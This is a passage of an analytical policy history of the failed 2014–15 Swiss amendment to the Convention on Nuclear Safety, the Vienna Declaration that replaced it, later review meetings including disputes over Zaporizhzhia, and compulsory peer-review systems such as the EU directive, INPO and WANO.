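That vote was weaker evidence of support than it looked, because the parties counted only those present and a government could want a conference without wanting the amendment. In *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), the Swiss regulator ENSI's own account, Wanner said that all the parties agreed the proposal contained one of the most important lessons of Fukushima, but that some resisted amending the treaty at all.

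The final vote requires a share of all the parties, not just those present, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. Countries without reactors count as much as the United States. Singapore, which had none, defended these countries' interest in nuclear safety at the conference. In *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*, Foo (2015) said that nuclear safety concerned every country because accidents can quickly cause problems across borders.

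But countries without reactors could not impose the amendment on others, because it would have bound only those that ratified it. If exactly 58 parties had ratified, the other 19 would have kept their old obligations, and those 19 could have included all the large opponents. The original treaty could not take effect until 17 countries with reactors had joined. The rules for amendments contain no such condition, so the Swiss text could have entered into force while leaving out most of the world's old reactors. The United States alone had about 100 of the world's 438 reactors.

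### The campaign against the amendment

After the April vote, the parties set up a working group to prepare the conference. Its chairman was Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, who became head of the IAEA in 2019. The group held eight sessions between July 2014 and 5 February 2015, and heard presentations from 14 countries and the European Commission. Its members agreed that the conference should decide by consensus, which would let any one country block the amendment.

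Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that by October the United States was lobbying against the proposal, and that Russia and Canada had also signalled their opposition. A senior State Department official compared it to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen, and said that anyone who wanted a new car should go and buy one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Swiss proposed two sentences about design goals and would have left the convention's system of reports and peer review unchanged.

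The conflict in Ukraine had brought relations between the United States and Russia to their worst since the Cold War. But at that month's meeting in Vienna, the Russian envoy praised his American counterpart, Eliot Kang, after the United States argued against the amendment. Bloomberg based this account on eight anonymous European and American diplomats, and US officials confirmed that the two delegations ended up on the same side.

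China and India gave the European initiative some support at this stage. According to the diplomats, countries building new reactors had less to fear from it, because adding safety features to a new design costs less than refitting an old plant.

### Old reactors in Europe and the United States

The most important practical objection to the amendment came from countries with old reactors. They argued that they would have to close these reactors, because modern safety features would be extremely expensive to add and sometimes impossible. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted in February 2015 that more than half the world's reactors were at least 30 years old. France and the United States show how much could depend on how the amendment was interpreted.

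After Fukushima, France's regulator required each plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment and structures meant to survive an extreme event and contain the fallout from an accident. Engineers were designing reinforced bunkers for back-up power, installing emergency cooling systems and strengthening the concrete bases under the oldest reactors. American power companies relied more on portable generators and reserves of cooling equipment.

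The French programme cost about 10 billion euros ($13 billion) for 59 reactors, or roughly $220 million each. The American one cost about $3 billion for around 100 reactors, or $30 million each. Industry estimates at the time put European spending at four to five times the American level. The two totals fit that ratio, but the French programme cost more than seven times as much per reactor.

If American companies had spent as much per reactor as the French, they would have paid about $22 billion, $19 billion more than they planned to. The amendment would probably have cost them much less, since it did not prescribe bunkers and each government could have decided which improvements were appropriate. But given the cost of the French programme, American companies would not have wanted other countries to treat it as the normal way to meet the goal. Cheap natural gas was already making it hard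 for American nuclear plants to compete.

Hibbs traces the difference to how the two sides paid for electricity. European regulators had made owners upgrade their plants continually for years, at a cost that tightly regulated monopolies could bear. American companies had to compete, and their regulator, the NRC, preferred cheaper, less intrusive measures that it considered effective. US rules did not require plants to install new safety equipment that the NRC judged too expensive.

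The American approach was not necessarily worse. A portable generator can serve whichever part of a plant has lost power, and a company can store it away from the danger. But someone has to bring it to the reactor and connect it during a disaster, while equipment in a bunker is already in place. The amendment did not specify which of these was good enough. A government that trusted its portable equipment could have defended it in its national report, though its audience might have included many European regulators who had demanded more.

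In a letter to two US senators that December, the NRC (2014) said media reports that cost motivated the United States were incorrect. This denial is hard to accept entirely, because American experts acknowledged that many old units might have to close if the treaty required major refits, and ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* records that many countries feared huge costs. The support from China and India in October also fits the cost explanation, although by February ENSI listed both among the major countries that had not consented.

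The United States could have avoided being bound by the amendment by not ratifying it, but it still campaigned against it, probably partly to protect its reputation. Bloomberg reported that the US nuclear industry would suffer if the measure passed, because other countries would think that the United States took safety less seriously. A company selling American reactors abroad would have had to explain why its government had not accepted a safety rule that most of Europe had. The amendment could therefore have put pressure even on countries that did not ratify it, which was an advantage for the Swiss and a reason for opponents to stop it before a vote.

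One European diplomat said the opponents objected on grounds of national sovereignty. This objection was much stronger against the 1986 and 2011 plans, which would have brought foreign experts into plants. Under the Swiss text, each government would have kept control of its inspections and licences, and no foreign body could have ordered it to do anything.

### What the words would have required

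Some governments complained that they could not tell what the amendment would require of them. On the day the April meeting closed, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said that a clear understanding of the amendment's technical concept was needed (IAEA, *Statement to Sixth Review Meeting of Contracting Parties*, 2014).

News reports interpreted the amendment differently. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, Switzerland wanted safety standards for new plants to apply to older ones too. Bloomberg said the goal was to require operators to install back-up systems to contain contamination. The amendment mentioned neither standards for new plants nor back-up systems. It also did not specify how long contamination had to last to be "long-term", or how a regulator should decide which improvements were "appropriate".

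An earlier Swiss idea was to ban the construction of new "Generation II" reactors, a loose label for most of the designs then in operation. It was dropped during the early discussions because the term was ambiguous.

Critics were right that the amendment was vague, but much of the convention was already just as vague. A vague duty to refit old plants was more worrying because refitting is expensive, and because opponents of nuclear power could have cited the duty's strictest reading in a national court or parliament.

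Wanner said that the declaration of February 2015 was in part more specific than his country's amendment, for example about early and large releases of radioactivity. Governments that agreed to this clearer language in a declaration could have put it into an amendment. Their refusal to do so suggests that they objected less to the amendment's ambiguity than to its legal force.

Companies that sell reactors also had reasons to care about the meaning. The American company Westinghouse had designed its AP1000 to keep a molten core inside the reactor vessel during a severe accident. The French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 had a "core catcher" outside the vessel instead. If the parties had later decided that only one of these methods met the goal, sellers of the other would have lost business. According to Hibbs, sellers urged their governments to make sure the treaty did not rule out their designs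 or favour their competitors'.

Hibbs says only that this may have affected how governments responded. The Swiss text set a goal without choosing a method, so the commercial danger depended on how the text was later interpreted. Commercial interests also do not explain Russia's position well. Russia exported more reactors than any other country, and a goal that new plants could meet might have helped it sell them. Russia more likely opposed the amendment because of its old reactors at home, including those of the Chernobyl type, though it did not give this reason publicly.

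### Delay and division

Opponents had a good argument that an amendment could take years to come into force. An amendment to another nuclear treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, was concluded on 8 July 2005 but did not take effect for Switzerland until 8 May 2016, according to its Swiss edition, *Amendement de la Convention du 26 octobre 1979 sur la protection physique* (2005). Switzerland had ratified it in October 2008, then had to wait more than seven years for enough other countries to do the same.

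At that pace, an amendment adopted in February 2015 would have taken effect in December 2025. It might well have taken longer, because the physical protection treaty required only two-thirds of its parties to ratify, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires three-quarters. The United States took about five years to ratify even the original convention, which it supported.

A senior US official said that ratification would have distracted the parties from pursuing full participation in the convention (Nasralla 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Some diplomats also thought that a more punishing treaty could put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. That worry was reasonable, because some governments had few staff for the reviews they already had to do. But the amendment contained no punishment, and a country that disliked it could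 have stayed in the convention under the old terms.

The delay was a reason to add a faster measure, but it did not rule out an amendment. Governments could have adopted the amendment along with a declaration promising to follow it until it took effect. Much of the delay that opponents predicted would also have come from their own failure to ratify.

Both sides warned of two levels of nuclear safety. Grossi told the conference that a "split, two tiered, two speed, two system regime", meaning a treaty whose parties had different obligations, would be a clear loss. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, used almost the same phrase to make the opposite case in *Diplomatic Conference of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2015). It thought two levels might develop because the treaty had not been amended, leaving the rest of the world with weaker obligations than the European Union's members had accepted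 in July 2014.

ASN had the better argument about reactors, because the difference in legal obligations already existed and rejecting the amendment did not reduce it. Grossi was concerned about the review meetings, which would have become more awkward if only some parties had to meet the Swiss goal. Countries under criticism might have stopped cooperating. Even so, the reviewers could have asked every country about the goal and recorded which ones had accepted it as law.

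### Why Switzerland did not force a vote

The Europeans were still preparing to negotiate an amendment in January 2015. A text of the Council decision dated 21 January authorised the European Commission to take part in the talks on behalf of Euratom and make sure any amendment was compatible with European law. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* reported that, by the end of the month, European diplomats were looking for a compromise that the United States and Russia could accept. Henry Sokolski, who ran an American non-proliferation group, said the European Union had "simply blinked".

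Support outside Europe may already have been weakening. The NRC had told the senators in December that more countries appeared to be questioning whether an amendment was necessary. The NRC was a party to the dispute and had an interest in saying so, but the European retreat a month later makes its claim more believable.

The conference met on 9 February. It was scheduled for five days but finished in one, because the working group had already drafted a declaration. The parties agreed at the start to proceed by consensus. They concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment, and unanimously adopted the declaration instead.

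To win a vote on the amendment, Switzerland would have needed 52 votes. The IAEA's attendance list names 70 countries and Euratom. All 28 members of the European Union were there, so Switzerland could have hoped for 29 votes, including its own. Of the other 41 countries, 13 had operating nuclear power plants, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Canada. If none of those 13 had voted for the amendment, Switzerland would have needed 23 of the remaining 28. These included Belarus, which was buying its first reactors from Russia, and several governments that had no obvious reason to oppose the United States on the matter.

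So the amendment could in theory have won a vote, but only with the support of a united Europe and nearly every country without reactors. Ratification would have been harder still. Even if all the EU countries, Euratom and Switzerland had ratified, the amendment would have needed another 28 parties. Each had its own parliament or cabinet to persuade, and most would have had no reactors to make the subject urgent.

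Wanner gave a different reason for not forcing a vote. He said it would have been "counterproductive" because, without the consent of the United States, China and India, even a successful vote would have left many reactors exempt. The likely supporters would have taken on few new duties, because they either had no nuclear plants or already had such requirements in their own law, as Switzerland, France and most of the European Union did.

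This is a strong reason to prefer a text that everyone would accept, provided they then act on it. It is weaker if the amendment was mainly useful for embarrassing the countries that refused it. When Switzerland gave up the amendment, it also gave up a public vote that would have shown which governments opposed the goal and which opposed only the procedure.

### How the governments explained the result

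Switzerland presented the outcome as a success for itself and for nuclear safety worldwide. According to ENSI, the declaration differed little from the original proposal, had all the parties' support and could take effect without delay. Wanner attributed the amendment's failure mainly to politics, saying that many countries could not have ratified it for domestic reasons. In the United States, for example, a treaty amendment would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Switzerland had spent more than a year on the proposal and had reason to describe the result generously, but it acknowledged that the principles were not legally binding.

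The United States argued that the convention worked because it was an incentive convention. Kang (2015), in *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, told the other parties that they could update their guidance immediately, without amending the treaty, and that this kept the convention modern and effective. He called the declaration a political commitment to reinvigorate the treaty's existing principles. Japan also supported adopting the declaration by consensus, according to its mission in Vienna (*Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety was adopted at the Diplomatic Conference*, 2015).

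Japan's own experience does not support Kang's confidence in peer pressure. At the 2008 review meeting, other parties urged Japan to review the earthquake safety of its reactors. They also criticised it for being slow to overhaul a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained under freedom of information law. The reviewers had noticed that Japan needed to look again at natural hazards, but they could not make it do so. Their warning did not precisely match what happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami did much of the damage. The criticism also stayed confidential, and a former French envoy had called the convention's secrecy "shocking" in 2005.

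Russia was pleased that the convention remained unchanged. Berdennikov (2015), in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, told the conference that one of its main results for Russia was preserving the convention's "integrity" and avoiding a split among the parties. He argued that governments would consistently carry out only decisions reached by consensus. He did not mention that Russia had itself called for changes to the convention in 2011.

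The next day, ASN, the French regulator, said in a statement that the declaration did nothing to strengthen countries' legal obligations and was inadequate given what was at stake after Fukushima. Grossi, who had persuaded the parties to accept the declaration, told reporters that they had concentrated on "what was achievable now".

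## The 2015 Vienna Declaration and what followed

In February 2015 the parties adopted a declaration of three principles, with instructions for using them in reviews. It keeps the Swiss goal that a reactor accident should not contaminate land for years, but applies it directly only to new plants. For existing plants, governments promised regular safety assessments and whatever improvements were "reasonably practicable or achievable".

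### How the two texts differ

The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains the full text. The table compares its main phrases with those of the Swiss amendment.

| Subject | Swiss amendment | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wording | Plants "shall be designed and constructed" | Plants "are to be designed, sited, and constructed"; the principles guide the parties "as appropriate" |
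| Existing plants | The same goal "shall also be applied" | Improvements should be "oriented to meet" the goal |
| Long-term contamination | "avoiding releases" that cause it | "mitigating possible releases" that cause it |
| Early or large releases | Not mentioned | New plants should avoid them |
| Assessing existing plants | No timing given | "periodically and regularly", throughout a plant's life |
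| Improving existing plants | "appropriate" improvements | "Reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, "in a timely manner" |
| IAEA safety standards | Not mentioned | National rules should "take into account" the relevant ones |

Treaty drafters use "shall" to create a duty and often choose phrases like "are to be" to avoid creating one. The declaration uses "shall" only once, where the parties decide what to put on the agenda of their next review meeting.

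The change from "avoiding" to "mitigating" was a smaller concession than it looks. A plant can reduce a release and still ruin the land around it, but the declaration also sets designers the goal of avoiding releases "large enough to require long-term protective measures", such as keeping people out of their homes for years. Few releases could cause lasting contamination without requiring such measures, so in practice this goal is close to the original one of avoiding contamination.

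The declaration is more specific than the Swiss proposal because it covers early releases, which happen before the authorities can protect the people nearby. Some of the dangerous substances in these releases, such as iodine-131, decay within weeks, so a plant could have met the Swiss goal on long-term contamination and still exposed its neighbours to a harmful dose.

According to ENSI, Wanner thought the declaration was also more specific than the convention about assessing existing plants, but this is only partly true. Article 14 already required systematic assessments throughout a plant's life, and the declaration added that they should be regular without saying how often. Article 6 already required all reasonably practicable improvements to be made urgently. For an old reactor, the declaration added very little beyond a goal to measure the plant against.

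### How it works without legal force

The declaration is a political commitment, so a government that ignored its principles would not breach the convention. But the declaration does make use of the convention's legal duty to report. The parties agreed that their national reports should also cover the principles, mainly under Article 18, and outline the improvements planned for existing plants. Other governments can then ask questions about both.

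The parties also asked the IAEA to pass the declaration to its Commission on Safety Standards, which would consider whether to add its technical content to the agency's standards. In November 2015 Argentina's nuclear regulator held an informal meeting in Buenos Aires on how to carry out the declaration. Experts from most of the parties attended, according to the IAEA.

Governments interpreted the declaration in different ways. The page *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*, on an information portal run by Germany's federal and state governments, says that existing plants should meet the technical criteria for new ones as far as possible. The declaration's principle on existing plants does not mention those criteria. The page also says that many countries might need to upgrade their reactors and that each would decide for itself whether to do so.

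### The first test, in 2017

The parties first reviewed one another on the principles in March and April 2017. *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (Jammal, 2017) records that a majority said their national rules already reflected the principles, or would when they started a nuclear power programme. Most of the parties with nuclear power expected no difficulty. A few reported technical problems and a lack of guidance on how to apply the principles to their existing reactors.

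So much agreement more likely means that the principles were loose enough for almost anyone to claim to follow them than that safety rules were good nearly everywhere. Cost had been a major objection to the Swiss text two years earlier, yet few parties now expected any trouble following the principles.

The written questions were more demanding than these general statements. The Czech regulator, SUJB, had to explain how national rules dealt with each part of the first principle, including the technical criteria for limiting a release. It answered that legislation taking effect in January 2017 "generally covers most of the principles".

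The parties disagreed about how much attention the declaration should get in future. Germany proposed writing it into the guidance documents for the review process, which would have made it a standard part of every country's report. According to Jammal, the closing sessions included a "significant amount of discussion" of the matter and three break-out sessions. The parties finally agreed that the principles "should continue to be reflected" in their actions and reports, which is roughly what they had said in 2015.

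The parties made less progress on the technical question of what counts as good enough. The declaration had called for a peer review of the criteria countries used, leading to a list of key areas for later meetings. In 2017 only some parties thought the criteria for improving plants deserved special attention at the next review meeting, and the decision was left to the next organisational meeting. There, the parties chose ageing management and safety culture for the special sessions instead.

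The 2017 meeting did make the reviews more open. The organisers broadcast parts of it online for the first time, although the discussions of individual countries stayed closed. The parties also agreed that the IAEA would publish every national report 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objected. According to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, all the reports then became public, which had never happened before.

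### Who has taken part since

The pandemic forced the parties to cancel their 2020 meeting and combine the eighth and ninth reviews in March 2023. Six years passed between meetings, although the convention allows no more than three. The tenth meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The table uses figures from Jammal and from the IAEA's 2023 and 2026 summaries.

| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
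| Parties to the convention | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 77 | 81 | 87 |
| Filed no national report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Asked no written questions | 21 | 30 | 33 |

The 98 parties are 97 countries and Euratom. Egypt, El Salvador, Iraq, Liberia, Mongolia, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe joined between the last two meetings. Iran, which started up its Bushehr plant in 2011, has still not joined.

None of the 13 parties that filed no report in 2026 had a nuclear power plant. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, filed its report late. The parties also answered nearly all of the 5,481 written questions, so reviews continued for the countries that matter most for reactor safety. The main effect of the missing reports is that fewer outsiders question those countries.

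The 2023 record is the best evidence of how well the declaration works as a reporting rule. All but one of the parties with operating plants covered the principles in their written reports, and the exception explained in its presentation how it met them. At the same meeting, eight parties had failed to file the report that the treaty legally required. Legal force evidently mattered less than whether a government had reactors and enough staff to write about them. However, adding a few paragraphs to a report takes little effort, so the record does not show that governments would have carried out expensive refits because of a political promise.

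### What the reviews found on old reactors

The summary of the 2026 meeting has one paragraph on the declaration. It records that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles", but not how many parties had reported on them or how many old reactors fell short of the goal. At the 2023 meeting, "some" parties had recalled the principle on existing plants during a discussion of ageing, but the meeting only encouraged countries to exchange experience on ageing.

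The parties identified ageing reactors as a common problem in 2017 and 2023, but not in 2026. That year they identified five: staffing, extreme weather, the use of AI in nuclear safety work, emergency preparedness and supply chains. The omission of ageing is surprising because many owners want to run their reactors for longer.

The reviews of individual countries contain more detail. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, reports that other countries praised France for trying to bring its second-generation reactors as close as possible to the safety level of new ones. They also named a question for the regulator to settle: whether the existing reactors could run for more than 60 years.

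France's refit is the kind that the Swiss amendment was meant to encourage, but it is not good evidence that the declaration worked, because France had ordered its "hardened core" of emergency equipment before 2015 and its regulator had wanted a stronger text. Better evidence would be a country that opposed the amendment and then refitted old reactors because of the declaration. The summaries of the three meetings do not mention such a country, though they rarely name individual countries.

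### Whether standards or laws changed

The IAEA's standards did change after Fukushima. In 2016 the agency issued seven volumes of safety requirements, including revised ones on nuclear power plant design and site evaluation. The declaration, adopted the year before, probably did not influence them, because the revisions were probably well advanced by then. When Rafael Grossi opened the conference that adopted the declaration, he said the Board of Governors would approve "key nuclear safety documents" in a few weeks' time, according to the IAEA.

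The Commission on Safety Standards considered the declaration, as the parties had asked, and saw no need to add to the standards. Jammal quotes its conclusion that the technical elements "are already reflected in the relevant Safety Requirements". The declaration may still have encouraged countries to use the revised standards, since its third principle is that countries should take them into account.

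European law influenced the declaration more than the reverse. The European Union had adopted a directive with similar safety objectives for its members in July 2014, seven months before the conference, and according to the German portal, the declaration incorporated those objectives. EU countries had to put the directive into national law regardless of what happened in Vienna. The new Czech legislation is therefore weak evidence of the declaration's influence, even though the Czech regulator cited the legislation when asked about the declaration.

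The effect outside Europe is harder to judge. Many governments told the 2017 meeting that their rules reflected the principles, but those rules may well have done so already in 2015. None of the three meeting summaries identifies a national law that a government changed because of the declaration.

### A promise from everyone or a law for some

The declaration's main advantage over the amendment was that it covered the United States, Russia, China and India. It also took effect at once. If the amendment had taken as long to enter into force as the one on protecting nuclear material, it would have done so around December 2025. By then, governments had already held two review meetings under the declaration.

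Critics saw the same events as a retreat. Bloomberg reported that diplomats had issued a non-binding pledge instead of adopting stricter rules. It quoted Wanner as saying that, without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's version, he said the goal "would not have been achieved" without their consent. These are probably two translations of the same German sentence, and ENSI's better fits his description of the outcome as a success.

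The critics are right that the main operators of old reactors avoided a new legal obligation, but these operators could also have avoided it by not ratifying the amendment. The declaration did better than a partly ratified amendment could have, measured by the number of reactors in countries that had to answer questions about the Swiss goal.

The declaration did less than an amendment would have to reveal which governments were unwilling to meet its goal. A government that refuses to ratify an amendment has to defend its refusal, but any government can say it supports the declaration's principles. After four rounds of national reports, an outsider still cannot learn from the meetings' summaries which old reactors could release enough radioactivity to make the surrounding land uninhabitable. The parties could correct this without amending the treaty by agreeing on a common way to report how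 far each plant falls short of the goal.

The declaration was probably a better way than the amendment to involve the big nuclear countries, but there is little sign that it changed their reactors, and the amendment might not have changed them either.

### The war and the Zaporizhzhia plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. The convention assumes that a government controls each plant and a regulator can inspect it. Ukraine has had neither control nor access at Zaporizhzhia since the seizure, and it told the 2023 meeting that it could only partially fulfil its obligations under the convention.

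The parties adopt each meeting's summary by consensus, so Russia and Ukraine both have to accept it. The 2023 summary mentions an armed conflict in Ukraine but not the Zaporizhzhia plant or who had seized it. Forty-one parties, about half of those present, responded with a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023). They regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions, since the dangers had come up in every country group. A Czech official chaired the meeting, and the Czech nuclear regulator's account, SUJB's *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded*, calls the summary's unanimous adoption a great success, given the circumstances.

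The dispute reached the national reports in 2026, when Russia claimed in its own that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. Euratom and 26 EU countries condemned the claim in a written statement that 11 other countries supported. They argued that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out its duties under ten articles of the convention, including those on regulation, staffing and emergency plans. The UK government said that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's attempt to do so.

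The summary states that one party had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict, but a footnote records that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia. The wording was more explicit than in 2023, and the EU countries welcomed it. According to ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), the parties reached consensus only after "lengthy and hard-fought debates" and Swiss mediation. The United States and Hungary had signed the 2023 statement but did not join the EU-led one in 2026.

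The technical reviews continued during the war, and Ukraine sent 276 questions to other countries. But the parties spent much of their effort on the wording of the summary, and the reviews could not return the plant to its regulator's control. A stronger treaty text on reactor design would not have helped, because the articles that the EU countries accused Russia of undermining were already legally binding.

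### Proposals since 2015

The summaries of the 2017, 2023 and 2026 meetings record no new proposal to make safety standards or outside reviews compulsory. In 2023 the parties "encouraged" one another to invite IAEA review missions regularly, including follow-up visits. Governments had chosen the same voluntary approach in the 2011 action plan.

The proposals in 2026 mostly concerned procedure. The parties agreed to an editorial review of their guidance documents and a survey of how well the review process was working. The summary mentions only one change to the wording of the treaty, a correction to the French version of a definition.

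France, Japan and Canada raised the more important question of what kinds of reactor the convention should cover. The treaty applies only to land-based civil nuclear power plants, but companies are developing new designs and new uses for reactors. The parties agreed that this needed a "thoughtful discussion" and asked the officers of the 2026 meeting to consider putting it on the agenda of the next organisational meeting. Widening the treaty's scope would bring more reactors under the existing duties without making those duties stricter. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

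## Where outside safety review did become compulsory

Some outside safety reviews are compulsory, although governments never made IAEA reviews compulsory worldwide. European Union countries must invite foreign experts to review their nuclear regulators, and companies that run reactors must admit review teams from their industry associations. United Nations agencies audit how well governments supervise airlines and ships. These reviewers can rarely give orders, so their influence depends largely on what a country or company would lose by refusing them.

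### The European Union

In January 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed binding rules on nuclear safety. Britain, Germany, Finland and Sweden were among the governments that blocked them, although Finland and West Germany had wanted compulsory worldwide standards in 1986. In May 2007 the EU's governments still described nuclear safety as "a national responsibility exercised where appropriate in an EU-framework". They did not adopt a nuclear safety directive, an EU law that each member country must write into national law, until 2009.

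The 2009 directive largely repeated duties these governments had already accepted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But the Commission can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking a directive, and the court can fine the country if it ignores the judgment. The directive also made outside review of regulators compulsory two years before Fukushima, by requiring each EU country to invite foreign experts to review its regulator at least once every ten years.

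After Fukushima, the EU's leaders went further and in March 2011 called for "stress tests" of nuclear power plants. Operators assessed how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and a loss of power or cooling, national regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries then reviewed the national reports and visited some of the plants. Taking part was voluntary, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined from outside the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) records that the tests identified possible improvements and that the peer reviews had been a good way of building confidence. This experience of being reviewed by other countries probably made a permanent rule easier for governments to accept.

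The Council adopted this amended directive on 8 July 2014. It requires several kinds of outside review:

- Each country must still invite an international peer review of its regulator and safety laws at least every ten years.
- At least every six years, starting in 2017, the countries assess their nuclear installations on one common topic. Each must invite all the others to review its assessment, publish the reports and follow up the relevant findings.
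- After an accident that calls for emergency measures outside the plant, the country must invite an international review without undue delay.

A host government thus loses its usual choice of whether to have a review. The regulators also choose the topic of the six-yearly reviews together, so no country can steer its reviewers towards its strengths. But the reviewers start from the country's own assessment and cannot demand entry to a plant that worries them. According to the directive's preamble, the summary report of each round should not rank plants by safety.

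The directive also sets a safety objective close to the one Switzerland was then proposing for the whole world. Plants must aim to avoid early radioactive releases, and large releases that would require protective measures without limit in area or time. The objective applies in full to plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014. For older plants it is only a reference for making "reasonably practicable safety improvements" in good time, and owners must reassess each plant against it at least every ten years.

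For old reactors, the EU's governments accepted nearly what the United States and Russia promised in Vienna seven months later, except that the EU's commitment is law and has a ten-year timetable. It does not require them to bring old reactors up to the level of new ones. According to EUbusiness, the EU preferred an objective to fixed technical requirements because fixed requirements quickly become obsolete and could hold back the industry's safety culture. With an objective, governments also avoided arguing about exactly which refits old plants needed.

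A government that disliked the directive could not opt out of it, because the Council can adopt nuclear safety law by qualified majority, which does not require every country's support. Germany had helped to block the 2003 proposal but was content with this directive. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, Germany achieved almost all its aims in the negotiations, although it had to amend its Atomic Energy Act to include the safety objective and the reviews every six years.

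The Court of Justice is probably better at enforcing the reviews than the improvements, because it is much easier for judges to establish that a country failed to invite reviewers on time than to decide whether a new cooling system was reasonably practicable. The directive leaves licensing to national regulators, so neither the court nor the Commission can use it to shut a reactor.

### American power companies and their insurers

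American power companies accepted compulsory reviewers much earlier, out of fear for their industry. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and two months later, in December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, said in the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that the industry had a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power and that an ultimatum made membership mandatory.

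The industry issued the ultimatum, which has no basis in law. Even so, INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States has been a member since INPO began. Members must meet INPO's performance objectives, which often go beyond the NRC's rules, and respond to every problem INPO's inspectors find.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site.

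That schedule means about 33 inspections a year in one country, while the IAEA sent six new missions to plants worldwide in the last year of its post-Fukushima action plan. INPO's 2007 budget was also much larger, at $81.6 million. That was about eight times what the IAEA's members had approved for nuclear safety and radiation protection in 1991, or about five times after adjusting for inflation.

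INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the companies' chief executives in private and reads out everyone's grades. The executive responsible for a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. The executives put much stronger pressure on each other than governments do under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because they control their plants' budgets and know that an accident at any one plant could ruin all their companies.

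Insurance gives companies a financial reason to act on INPO's findings. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, have instructed INPO to share their inspection reports with NEIL, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it can insure those members. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's head can raise the matter with the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which by INPO's account would limit the company's ability to get insurance. The NRC requires reactor operators to carry insurance, so a suspended company might have trouble keeping its plant running. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, so how insurers would respond to a suspension was still untested then.

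Outsiders see very little of this. Members must keep the reports confidential and avoid using them in lawsuits, and people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. INPO does encourage plants to let NRC staff read their results on site, and it notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. If it finds a defect that federal rules require the owner to report, it must make sure the NRC receives the report.

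INPO credits the system with large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical American plant ran at 63 percent of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent of capacity, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. These figures are good evidence that the plants became more reliable, but INPO's system may not account for all of the improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had financial reasons to keep reactors running. The visits did not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, which INPO attributed partly to the plant's poor safety culture.

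New companies may now be less willing to join INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies do not yet run a power plant, so they have not refused an inspection. Insurers may bring them in later, since insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. But the low membership coincides with plans for fewer government inspections, which the NRC's chair has justified partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. The chair also describes INPO's assessments as far more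 intrusive than the NRC's.

### The worldwide association of operators

After Chernobyl, power companies applied the same idea internationally, signing the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. According to WANO, its first review team visited the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. For more than a decade, companies could decline a review. In the mid-2000s, peer reviews became an obligation of membership, with one due every six years (WANO, 2019).

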